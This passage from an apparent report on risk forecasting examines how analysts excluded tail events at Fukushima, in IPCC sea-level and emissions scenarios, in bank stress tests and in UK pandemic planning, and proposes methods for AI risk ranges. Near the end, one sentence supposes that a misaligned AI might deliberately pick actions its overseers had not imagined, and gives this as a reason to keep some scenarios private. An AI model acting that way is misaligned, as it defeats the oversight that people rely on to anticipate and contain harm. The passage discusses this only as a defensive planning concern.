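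Combined failures cause the most trouble. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid once every ten years, and each of its two emergency generators has a one in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years, and an analyst who excludes events rarer than once in 10,000 years would drop that scenario. But if a flood that comes once in 1,000 years would disable the grid connection and both generators together, a total loss of power is about 100 times as likely as the analyst thought.

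### Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, was originally designed to withstand a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In its 2015 report on the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency traced this figure to the wave that reached a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The designers had no records of past tsunami heights at the site or of earthquakes directly offshore, and they treated this as support for the low figure. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible. Yet Chile and Alaska had both had earthquakes of about that size in the 1960s, and in both places one tectonic plate slides under another, as at the Japan Trench off Japan's east coast.

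The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised its defences to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres in 2002, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. In 2009 it raised its estimate of the highest tsunami to 6.1 metres, using newer data on tides and the sea floor. Both revisions used a Japan Society of Civil Engineers method that assumed no earthquake in the part of the trench opposite the plant would cause a tsunami, so better data could refine the estimate but couldn't make it account for such an earthquake.

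A government earthquake research body had proposed a model without that assumption in 2002. TEPCO tried the model in 2008 with a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima and calculated waves of between 8.4 and 15.7 metres (Japan Press Weekly, 2011). The main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea.

A TEPCO spokesman later defended setting the result aside, describing the calculation in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* as a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". No tsunami was known to have started in that part of the trench, so engineers had no past event on which to base such a model. The Asahi Shimbun newspaper's *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008* (2011) reports that a senior manager saw the result in June 2008, that TEPCO asked the Society of Civil Engineers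 to review the modelling methods, and that the company showed the regulator the figures on 7 March 2011.

Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a wave of about 14 metres over the plant. The water flooded emergency generators, switchgear and cooling pumps. The cores of three reactors melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working and supplied power to Units 5 and 6, neither of which suffered core damage.

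The 2008 calculation got the wave's height right but underestimated the earthquake, which released about ten times as much energy as the one TEPCO had modelled. Asking for a review of such an uncertain result was reasonable, but the review was still going on in March 2011, and for almost three years TEPCO had treated the wave's probability as zero. The IAEA found that the company had taken no interim measures against the higher wave and that the regulator hadn't asked for any.

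Even strong doubts about the calculation wouldn't have justified that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TEPCO's engineers had given the new model only a 10% chance of being right, and that the model predicted a 15-metre wave once every 500 years. By the model-error formula, the yearly chance of such a wave would have been at least one in 5,000, twice the British limit for a design basis. A new sea wall might have been hard to justify on that figure, but watertight doors or a spare generator on higher ground would have been much cheaper.

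### What the investigators found

The Japanese parliament's Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was "manmade" and that its direct causes had all been foreseeable. It found that TEPCO had contradicted itself by citing a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was unlikely, while also arguing that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to use for tsunami safety. Both arguments delayed countermeasures.

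The commission also found that the regulator had told operators they didn't need to consider a total loss of power, because the probability was small and other measures were in place. The regulator then asked the operators to write the justification. A numerical cut-off would have done little to prevent this, since the people who wanted to exclude the scenario were also supplying the reasons for excluding it.

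The investigators disagreed about how much damage the earthquake did before the tsunami arrived. The IAEA found no sign that the shaking had harmed the main safety systems, while the parliamentary commission thought it might have caused a small leak at Unit 1. Both blamed the lack of preparation for a large tsunami, so their disagreement hardly affects the case against leaving such a tsunami out of the assessment.

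The 2013 rules from Japan's new regulator require operators to reassess earthquakes and tsunamis and to guard against one cause disabling all the safety systems at once. The IAEA concluded more broadly that historical data alone is not enough to set a design basis, and that owners should reassess hazards periodically and act promptly on what they find. It said they also need to consider hazards that strike together or in sequence, and that hit several reactors at once.

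European regulators changed the screening step. Their joint standards of 2014 still let analysts drop a natural hazard, but only if they are highly confident that it is extremely unlikely, and warn against dropping one that could threaten the plant in combination with others. This is better than a probability cut-off alone because analysts must also consider how good the knowledge behind the probability is, much as Glette-Iversen and colleagues recommend. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because analysts still have to decide which combinations to study, and 20 hazards make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

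### Sea level without the fastest ice

In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published a table of projected ranges for sea level rise by the 2090s. The table, reproduced by RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, gave 18 to 38 centimetres for the lowest emissions scenario and 26 to 59 for the highest. According to the table's heading, the ranges excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

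Ice sheets lose mass when they melt and when their glaciers slide into the sea and break up. For its sea-level ranges, the IPCC assumed that this flow would continue at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but ice-sheet models couldn't reproduce this, so the IPCC had no basis for projecting it. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes the IPCC as saying that larger values "cannot be excluded", but that it understood the effects too poorly to give their likelihood or an upper bound. For illustration, the IPCC added that the upper ends of its ranges would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow increased in line with temperature.

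People repeated the numbers more often than the heading. The previous report, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres, so an upper limit of 59 made it look as if scientists had cut their worst case by a third. Within weeks, RealClimate had to correct several inaccurate versions, and it warned that "up to 59 cm" was not the full story. Even Skeptical Science, a website that corrects misunderstandings about the climate, summarised the projection as 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It then explained that the sea was rising near the top of the projected range, mainly because of the rapid ice flow that the models lacked.

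The IPCC's ranges have risen a good deal, though nobody can check a forecast for the 2090s yet. Its 2021 report included the processes scientists understood reasonably well in its main range and described the rest in a separate "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline.

| Report | Lowest emissions | Highest emissions | Beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 18 to 38 cm | 26 to 59 cm | Larger values possible, no upper bound |
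| 2021 | 28 to 55 cm | 63 to 101 cm | Nearly 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 can't be ruled out |

The two rows use slightly different start and end dates and different highest-emissions scenarios, but these differences can't explain most of the change in the upper end of the range. The low end of the 2021 range for high emissions is above the top of the 2007 range.

In the storyline, floating ice shelves around Antarctica break up early, the tall cliffs of ice behind them collapse under their own weight, and Greenland melts faster than expected. The IPCC had low confidence in these figures and gave no precise probability. But a flood barrier's designer can use "nearly 2 metres, low confidence" to decide whether the foundations should be strong enough for a higher wall later, and could not do so with a heading that only says something is missing.

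Readers could easily take the storyline's "low-likelihood" label as a finding that the collapse is rare. But likelihood estimates are weak for processes that nobody can model well. The IPCC's main ranges are also only "likely" ones, meaning the true value has at least a 66% chance of falling inside them, so up to about a third of the probability may lie outside.

### Unlikely or impossible to calculate?

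The two kinds of exclusion need different corrections. If analysts drop an event because it seems unlikely, others can ask for the probability, compare it with a cut-off and look for mistakes in the argument. Analysts left out the magnitude 9 earthquake for this reason, although the examples of Chile and Alaska were good evidence against doing so. When analysts leave out an event because they can't calculate it, there is no probability to check, so they can only publish the result as incomplete and add a rough allowance for the missing part, as the IPCC did in 2021.

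The 2008 tsunami calculation shows how easily an event that is too uncertain to model comes to be treated as very unlikely. TEPCO objected that it had no reliable model of the wave's source, which is a reason for uncertainty. It then left its defences as they were, which made sense only if the wave was very unlikely.

AI forecasts leave events out for different reasons. Murray and colleagues dropped hobbyists' attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, while people who extrapolate METR's time horizons leave out a plateau because they can't estimate it. A reader who sees only the final range can't tell which reason explains an omission, and would probably assume that everything outside the range is improbable.

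### An upper bound mistaken for a forecast

Climate researchers have also made the opposite mistake. In 2011, modellers published four greenhouse gas pathways so that research groups could run their climate models on the same inputs. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the extra energy the gases would trap by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It assumed no climate policy, a tripling of carbon dioxide emissions and a fivefold increase in coal use. In 2013, the IPCC's best estimate for this pathway was 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century.

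Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) that RCP8.5 stood at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. Its developers meant it as a worst case, but many researchers who used it and many people who reported on their work called it "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of doing nothing. Hausfather and colleagues attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

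"90th percentile" means that about 90% of the published no-policy scenarios had lower emissions. Those scenarios were not a random sample of possible futures, and the percentile doesn't account for the chance that governments would adopt climate policies. The probability of emissions that high was therefore probably well below 10%, although nobody calculated it.

Critics of the worst-case climate scenario focused on its assumption that the world would return to coal. In 2017, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that such a return was "exceptionally unlikely" and questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

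The pathway also had serious defenders. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario*, summarise their arguments:

- Emissions had roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, and some researchers held that total emissions to date were still consistent with it.
- Some risks appear only at high levels of warming, so scientists need a high pathway to study them.
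- Warming can release more carbon dioxide and methane from nature, so lower human emissions could still produce the conditions in the pathway.

The first argument was reasonable when coal use was soaring, but it is weak now that emissions have flattened. Over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways. The second argument justifies running the scenario but not calling it business as usual. The third is the strongest because it concerns a real gap in the models, but assuming that people will burn an implausible amount of coal is a confusing way to account for carbon escaping from thawing soil.

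The mislabelling distorted estimates of progress as well as harm. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) finds that warming in 2100 would be about 1.7°C lower under current policies than under RCP8.5's successor. He attributes only about 0.7°C of that gap to real progress in cutting emissions. The rest exists because the higher pathway was never likely. Treating that pathway as the baseline would overstate progress by a factor of more than two.

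It also gave opponents of climate policy an easy target. When researchers retired the pathway in 2026, President Trump announced that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC had not created the pathway or made any such admission, and that a scenario isn't a prediction. But years of calling the pathway business as usual had made the accusation sound plausible.

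### A lower top for the climate range

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the seven scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC report. They judged the top of the old emissions range "implausible" because renewable energy had become cheap, governments had adopted climate policies, and recent emissions had grown too slowly to match it. The new top scenario, High, has emissions "as high as plausible". In it, governments abandon their climate policies, countries turn inwards and clean technology stops getting cheaper.

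Hausfather ran the highest pathway from each generation through the same simple climate model, which makes them comparable:

| IPCC report | Highest pathway | Central estimate for 2100 | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A1FI | 4.6°C | 3.5 to 6.1°C |
| 2013 | RCP8.5 | 4.9°C | 3.7 to 6.5°C |
| 2021 | SSP5-8.5 | 4.6°C | 3.5 to 6.2°C |
| Next | High | 3.3°C | 2.6 to 4.4°C |

The bottom of the range moved too. The lowest of the old scenarios had assumed that emissions would start to fall quickly in 2020. They didn't, so every new scenario passes 1.5°C of warming at least temporarily. The range for 2100 has shrunk from 1.5–4.7°C to 1.6–3.3°C.

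Van Vuuren and colleagues are unusually open about how they set these limits. They call plausibility a subjective judgment, accept that the future could fall outside their range, and state that High is neither business as usual nor a baseline for the other scenarios. They also note that all seven scenarios assume climate change does no damage to society. This assumption prevents double counting when researchers estimate the damage later, but it makes High less realistic than the others because High has the most warming.

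They define "plausible" as having a "non-negligible" likelihood but don't say what counts as negligible. They give no probabilities because they think the methods for calculating them involve too many contested choices. A reader therefore can't tell whether the High scenario has a one in ten or a one in 1,000 chance. RCP8.5 also lacked a probability, and many readers took it to mean "business as usual". The plain name and explicit warnings should help this time, but a rough probability band would help more.

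Lowering the upper limit on emissions doesn't limit warming to the same extent. Spratt, a climate writer, argues in *Avoiding 'worse-case' climate warming is big news. But is it true?* (2026) that the climate may still be heading for dangerously high temperatures. The table supports part of his case. The High scenario still has a 5% chance of more than 4.4°C of warming by 2100, a level close to the old central estimates, and its temperatures keep rising after 2100.

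The new design handles that uncertainty better than the old one. Earlier climate models mostly ran on fixed concentrations of carbon dioxide, so they couldn't show what would happen if warming made forests and oceans absorb less of it. Most of the new runs start from emissions and let each model calculate the concentration. This directly addresses the defenders' point about natural feedbacks. The researchers therefore cut the range of human choices while widening the range of physical responses.

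The sea-level storyline still needs the same treatment. The IPCC attached its figure of nearly 2 metres by 2100 to SSP5-8.5, the pathway modellers have now dropped. Lower emissions make ice collapse less likely, but scientists don't know how much warming would start it. If the next report drops the storyline along with the pathway, it will leave out rapid ice loss for a second time.

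## What happened when banks and pandemic planners left events out?

Banks and health departments have records of crashes and epidemics going back centuries, much further than nuclear engineers' records of accidents. Before 2008, banks estimated their risks mostly from the calmest recent part of their record. British pandemic planners looked back a century but used influenza to represent all other diseases.

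### The days that value at risk leaves out

Value at risk is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed on a stated share of days, often 99%. If a bank puts its one-day value at risk at $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. JP Morgan helped develop the measure after the stock market crash of October 1987, when its chairman wanted a daily estimate of how much the bank could lose if the next day went relatively badly.

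The figure doesn't measure how much a bank would lose on those days. A bank that would lose $11 million and a bank that would lose $5 billion can both report a value at risk of $10 million. To estimate those losses, analysts often assumed that gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are very rare. Under that assumption, a bank with a value at risk of $10 million would lose more than $20 million only about once in 2,500 years.

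In August 2007, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Haldane (2009), in *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, calculated that under a normal distribution even a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen only once in about 13.7 billion years. Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, preferred the simpler explanation that the model was wrong. The formula from Ord and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because the chance that the model was flawed was far greater than the probability the model gave for such losses.

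Bookstaber (2009) told a committee of the US Congress that value at risk can't measure the risk of a crisis, because prices then stop moving together in their usual ways, but that it is still useful in normal times. But regulators also let banks use it to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. According to the *Turner Review*, the British regulator's 2009 account of the crisis, banks often calculated it from only 12 months of prices. The figure fell after a quiet year, which could be just when the real risk was highest, and banks could then take bigger positions with the same capital.

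### A calm decade and a housing market that hadn't crashed

Haldane compared British data from 1998 to 2007 with records that begin in 1857 for most of the economic measures, 1954 for house prices and 1693 for shares. The table gives the standard deviation of each, in percentage points.

| Measure | 1998 to 2007 | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Unemployment | 0.6 | 3.4 |
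| Retail price inflation | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Growth in earnings | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| House price inflation | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Monthly change in share prices | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on recent data. In a typical month, share prices varied as much during the calm decade as they did across the three-century record, so an analyst looking at ordinary months would have seen no warning. But the long record scored 16 times higher on a standard measure of how heavy the tails are.

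British rules required banks to simulate a one-in-25-year recession. In 2007, the largest fall in GDP over the previous 25 years was 1.4%, while the average one-in-25-year fall in the long record is 3.8%. A bank that used only the previous 25 years could follow the rule and still test a recession less than half as deep as it should have.

American mortgage analysts had a similar problem. According to Lambert (2022), in *Wall Street*, house prices fell nationwide by 10% or more only in the Great Depression and the slump that began in 2007. Many databases of individual loans went back only to 1998 and contained no sustained fall in prices. In 2005, analysts at one bank declined to project losses for price growth below 2.5% a year because they had no data on it, much as the IPCC had left out the ice-sheet effects it couldn't calculate.

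Analysts at Lehman Brothers did include a "meltdown" in their 2005 scenarios, with house prices falling 5% a year for three years, and predicted losses of about 17% of the money lent. Prices then fell slightly faster than that, and estimates made in 2008 put the losses at 17% to 22%. But as economists quoted by Econlib (2013) point out, the analysts had given the meltdown a probability of only 5%. They gave 80% to scenarios in which prices kept rising by at least 5% a year.

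One crash doesn't prove that 5% was too low. The analysts' more obvious mistake was not discussing what the meltdown would do, because an event can be inside the range and still have no effect on anyone's decisions. The meltdown was the only scenario that threatened securities with the top credit rating, AAA, which investors treat as almost certain to pay out. A 5% chance of that scenario is hard to reconcile with the rating.

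Running many scenarios is no protection either. Moody's, one of the main rating agencies, ran 1,250 economic scenarios on each pool of risky mortgages. The FCIC, the American commission that investigated the crisis, learned in an interview that Moody's had adjusted the model until its predicted losses matched the views of the company's own mortgage analysts. The adjustment could have raised or lowered the predicted losses, but a model set up this way was unlikely to give results far from the analysts' views.

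Löffler (2009), a finance professor, thinks critics blame the standard models too much. In his view, the crash surprised banks because risk managers didn't use the tools they had or senior managers overruled them. Some forecasts support him. National Mortgage News reported that Moody's Economy.com, an economics firm in the same group as the rating agency, saw "high" odds that national house prices would fall in 2007.

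### Why banks tested themselves gently

A stress test is meant to cover the days that value at risk leaves out. The bank supposes a particular disaster, such as a deep recession, and works out what it would lose. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the regulator asked a group of banks which disasters they tested, and found that the tests were very modest.

Haldane and his colleagues expected bankers to explain the lack of severe stress tests by saying that people forget old disasters, or that it is hard to trace how one bank's failure spreads to others. One banker said instead that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. If a shock that large came, he said, the people running the tests would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. The other bankers in the room stared at their shoes.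 When the crisis came, the banker lost his bonus and the government stepped in.

This is one remark at one meeting, but other evidence fits it. When officials later asked banks to run a common scenario that resembled the crisis then under way, some replied that it would take months. Haldane concluded that the banks had been using stress tests to satisfy regulators rather than to manage risk.

### Scenarios written by supervisors

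Haldane proposed that the authorities design the scenarios, since they ought to be less likely to forget disasters, and that banks also run reverse tests, which start from the bank's failure. Supervisors in many countries, including the Federal Reserve in the United States and the Bank of England in Britain, now write the main scenario and usually aim for one that is "severe but plausible". Their staff won't lose a bonus over a harsh scenario, but they still have to decide what counts as plausible, and even a very severe scenario can miss the next shock.

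In February 2022, the Federal Reserve published a severe scenario for its bank stress tests, with 10% unemployment and short-term interest rates close to zero. That year, it raised its own rate above 4% in response to inflation. Silicon Valley Bank held a large stock of long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise, and it failed in March 2023. The bank wasn't due to take the stress test until 2024. But even with a deeper recession, the 2022 scenario would have been a poor way to find the bank's weakness, because falling rates would have made its bonds more valuable.

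Identifying the right scenario helps only if someone acts on it. *Northern Rock risk revealed in 2004* (Cohen and Giles, 2009) reports that British authorities ran a secret exercise in 2004 that identified the mortgage lender Northern Rock as the weak link in the banking system. The exercise also showed how Northern Rock's failure could spread to HBOS, then the country's largest mortgage lender. Northern Rock collapsed in September 2007, and HBOS later needed a rescue. The authorities had about three years' warning, as the Tokyo Electric Power Company did after its 2008 tsunami calculation.

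### The reasonable worst case

British governments use a classified national risk assessment to plan for emergencies. Officials group similar risks together and describe each group with a single scenario, the reasonable worst case, which is supposed to be challenging but plausible. They estimate its likelihood and impact, and departments and local services plan for it.

The 2014 assessment for pandemic influenza, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), assumed that up to 50% of the population would have symptoms and that up to 2.5% of those people would die. That comes to 1.25% of the population, or about 750,000 people. The officials themselves warned that combining the figures could mislead, because a pandemic was relatively unlikely to reach both extremes. If each extreme had a 10% chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1%.

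Planners didn't prepare fully for that number. Under the 2016 assessment, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, local services were to aim to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 deaths, partly for practical reasons, and to expect national help beyond that. According to official guidance in the Inquiry's evidence (2023), the planning figures also didn't account for antiviral drugs, antibiotics or modern hospital care.

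### Influenza and everything else

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The national assessment had only two scenarios for infectious disease in people, with these numbers of deaths:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | New disease other than influenza |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
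| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, a number that falls in the large gap between the columns. The assessment's range therefore covered the number of deaths, but the assessment had no scenario for a disease other than influenza that could spread to everyone.

Officials left out a coronavirus pandemic because they assumed that influenza was representative enough of all pandemics. The probability cut-off almost certainly wasn't the cause. The 2014 and 2016 assessments dropped any risk with less than a one in 20,000 chance of happening in five years, or about one in 100,000 a year. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, since there had been three in the twentieth century. A coronavirus pandemic could have been a thousand times less likely than that and still have been above the cut-off.

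The figure of 200 deaths came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which health services contained. In 2013, the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had called another such event probable but said it could not yet estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. The health department used SARS as its only model, and so gave a low figure for an impact that the committee had been unable to estimate. Hallett calls this a significant error, and considers that SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

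The two scenarios also contained opposite assumptions about stopping the disease. For new diseases, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. For influenza, they left out all countermeasures because their effect was hard to predict. That was a reasonable way to calculate a worst case, but planners came to treat mass illness as inevitable and concentrated on coping with it. Nobody had planned for contact tracing on the scale of a pandemic, because it was part of the new-disease scenario, with 200 deaths. The assessment also left out the side effects of a lockdown. Lockdown was part of the cause of a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

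Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that her team didn't have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. That is a fair point, since the team had to cover every kind of emergency, but a third scenario, for a new disease that spreads as easily as influenza, would have cost very little compared with the pandemic.

The 2022 assessment added more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases, and guidance on the people each risk would hurt most. Hallett welcomed the changes but found them incomplete. She recommended that governments stop relying on single worst cases, assess a range of scenarios for each risk, and consider how to prevent it. The UK government replied that it had announced a review of national resilience in July 2024 in direct response to the report.

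### 65,000 deaths that didn't happen

In 2009, British planners made the opposite mistake. A new influenza virus, swine flu, reached the country in April, and the government published three worst cases in little more than three months. Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, an independent review for the government, gives the figures and the deaths recorded around the same time:

| Published | Worst case for deaths | Recorded deaths |
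|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 65,000 | 10 (6 July) |
| 3 September | 19,000 | 60 (21 August) |
| 22 October | 1,000 more | 137 (29 October) |

By March 2010, 457 people had died, less than a hundredth of the July figure. Scientists had overestimated the danger mainly because many infected people had mild symptoms or none and weren't counted, so the share of infected people who died looked much higher than it was.

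The chief medical officer for England explained that the numbers were not predictions, and some journalists reported them correctly. But many people still thought the government expected 65,000 deaths. Hine thought this was partly because the term "reasonable worst case" sounds reasonably likely, whereas the scenario combined the most pessimistic value for every input. She found considerable unease about the method among the people involved, but nobody seems to have argued persuasively for other scenarios.

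The modellers forecast the second wave very accurately from the end of the first, but the government never used those forecasts in public because it was still focused on the worst case.

Hine recommended reviewing how officials calculate and publish reasonable worst-case scenarios, and reconsidering the term. She also wanted ministers to consciously decide, early in a pandemic, whether to prepare for the worst case or to prepare for the most likely outcome while watching for changes. The 2019 risk assessment still used a single reasonable worst case.

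The response cost £1.2 billion, including about £655 million spent on preparations before the outbreak, according to Williams (2010). Britain ordered enough vaccine to give everyone two doses, but one dose turned out to be enough for most people. It had ordered 90 million doses from its main supplier, which had refused a break clause. The two sides did not agree until April 2010 that Britain would take just under 35 million of them.

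The figure of 65,000 can't be the reason for most of this spending, because ministers signed the original vaccine contracts three weeks before publishing it. Hine judged the preparations good value and the response proportionate. The overestimate therefore did fairly little harm compared with the gap that Covid-19 exposed, although a government that keeps announcing disasters that don't happen will lose public trust.

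### Who pays for a harsher scenario?

Banks, supervisors and health officials all relied on a single agreed scenario to represent everything that could go wrong. Each scenario looked severe enough to defend, so it was easy to overlook the kinds of events it left out, such as rising interest rates or a contagious coronavirus.

People who choose a scenario often face personal consequences for making it harsher, which helps explain which way they err. A banker who ran a severe test risked an argument with management and gained nothing. The evidence about pandemic planners is weaker, since Hammond described a lack of staff, not a personal interest in mild scenarios. In 2009, officials had the opposite incentive. They could expect blame for avoidable deaths if they underestimated swine flu, while taxpayers would pay for any unused vaccine.

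AI developers' position is closer to the banks'. They write most of their own risk scenarios and choose their own safety margins, and a harsher scenario could delay a product or require expensive security. If they get it wrong, much of the harm will fall on other people. Even the EU's Code of Practice leaves the scenarios largely to the companies, so no supervisor gives every developer the same test. Developers can still act against these incentives. Anthropic, for example, announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research before it had observed the full acceleration in its current models.

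The remedy of looking further back is much harder to apply to frontier AI. Haldane could show that ten years of data were misleading because he had 150 years to compare them with. Pandemic planners had only three pandemics in a century to work from. That record is compatible with a yearly chance of anywhere from about 0.6% to 9%, but it is still enough to justify planning for another. Frontier AI has no long record, and results from models released two years ago describe systems that few attackers would still choose.

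The closest comparison to AI forecasts is probably the new mortgage securities, which agencies rated even though, in the words of the *Turner Review*, "no historic record existed". The ratings predicted risk badly, and the agencies had to cut them rapidly once the crisis began. But the securities depended on house prices, which had a record going back at least to the 1930s. Some parts of an AI forecast also have a record, such as the damage from ordinary cybercrime or the death toll of past epidemics, but there is none of how a much more capable AI system would affect those numbers.

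## How should the range be set?

Regulators, researchers and planners have proposed several ways to choose a range when there is no long historical record. Most of these methods come from older fields, and few people have tried them on AI.

### Upper bounds for limits, rougher estimates for choices

As Jackson and colleagues point out, a regulator enforcing a safety limit may need an upper bound, while an official choosing between safeguards can manage with a rougher estimate. Suppose one risk model puts yearly cybercrime losses at $200 million and another puts them at $2 billion, but in both, stricter login checks prevent twice as much harm as staff training. The official can ignore this disagreement, but a regulator enforcing a legal limit of $1 billion can't, because only the second estimate exceeds it.

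A regulator can set the upper bound at a named percentile, such as the loss that forecasters are 95% sure the true figure won't exceed. This answers the objection that someone can always imagine a worse case, so no AI model would ever pass. People will still argue about the tail, but they will be estimating the same quantity.

Central estimates are the natural choice for ranking safeguards, but they can undervalue a safeguard that works mainly against rare disasters if they give those disasters almost no weight. The official should therefore repeat the ranking with the upper bound and see whether the order changes.

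### Working backwards from the failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended the method after the financial crisis. Its *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) reports that before the crisis, banks' "severe" scenarios typically produced losses no larger than three months' earnings, and boards often regarded extreme scenarios as implausible. Extreme outcomes are harder to dismiss in a reverse test, because failure is assumed at the start and only its cause is open to debate.

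Before the crisis, most senior managers saw little value in reverse stress tests because failure seemed so remote. Some banks later told the Basel Committee that the tests had helped them find concentrations of risk, though the Committee gives no figures. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority now requires some firms to run reverse stress tests on their business plans, as its *Reverse stress testing* (2015) explains.

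*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes the usual mathematical approach, which is to fix an extreme loss and find the combination of causes that is most likely given that loss. Suppose a simulation covers 10,000 years, and hospitals across the country shut down in 50 of them. If 30 of those 50 shutdowns began with a password stolen from a supplier, that is the most likely cause of a shutdown, even though shutdowns that began this way occurred in only 0.3% of the simulated years.

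In *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience*, Smith, Gaiewski and colleagues (2025) applied the method to American imports of copper wire. They assumed imports had fallen by 5%, 20% or 50% and used trade data to find the most likely causes. Lost shipments from Canada were by far the largest contributor at all three levels.

The main difficulty is that many different combinations of events can lead to the same failure. When Smith and colleagues traced the 5% loss back to copper ore, the main sources were Turkey, Spain, Brazil, the United States and Georgia in one version of their calculation, and Canada, the United States, Australia, Taiwan and Papua New Guinea in another. The calculations also depend on how countries' trade has varied in the past, so this approach would be a poor way to find an unprecedented attack.

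*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that reverse tests suit AI agents because nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance. A simpler version needs no historical data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes methods that start from a failure and work backward to how it could happen. For example, attackers can keep a hospital network shut for a week only if they get in and the backup systems also fail. There may be dozens of ways in, but a week-long shutdown always requires the backups to fail, so strengthening them protects the hospital even against attacks nobody has thought of.

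### Writers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to add scenarios to the list. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and insurance underwriters estimate its probability and cost. The agency adds their figures to the running total, publishes the story with the new estimate, and starts another round. The agency stops when another story would cost more to write and price than the extra knowledge is worth.

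The writers and underwriters work separately so that the underwriters can be sceptical. A writer's job is to make a disaster vivid, which also makes it seem more likely. An underwriter who didn't invent the story can more easily give it a probability close to zero.

The paper also gives a formula for what an analyst misses without this process. If imagined catastrophes happen λ times a year and cost ξ each on average, and the analyst would have noticed a share π of them anyway, the estimate of yearly losses is too low by:

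(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If such a catastrophe happens once in 50 years and costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who notices only 30% of that loss misses $140 million a year.

This formula assumes much of what it is supposed to show. It treats the underwriters' estimates as the standard of accuracy, and the wider model assumes that their errors in estimating losses average out to zero. The paper acknowledges that if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, a single exaggerated estimate could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban a technology.

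American terrorism insurance provides only partial evidence. In one exercise, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material across part of Atlanta. They did not have to estimate the probability of the attack, which for AI is harder to estimate than the losses.

Publishing the stories could also help attackers. *Dark Speculation* adds that a misaligned AI might deliberately choose actions that its overseers had not imagined, and suggests keeping some scenarios private.

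### Dropping scenarios by expected loss

A long list of scenarios then has to be shortened. Besides its probability cut-off, Britain's national risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. A cut-off based only on probability can discard most of the expected loss, as in the earlier example of a national power cut.

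Screening on probability times consequence avoids that mistake. The following table is an invented list of AI-assisted crimes in one country.

| Scenario | Happened in the past five years? | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of fraud with cloned voices | Yes | 50% | $400 million | $200 million |
| Ransomware at a hospital group | Yes | 20% | $500 million | $100 million |
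| Data theft from a large retailer | Yes | 30% | $100 million | $30 million |
| Amateurs black out a region | No | 0.5% | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Gang corrupts banks' payment records | No | 0.2% | $50 billion | $100 million |
| Deliberately caused epidemic | No | 0.05% | $1 trillion | $500 million |
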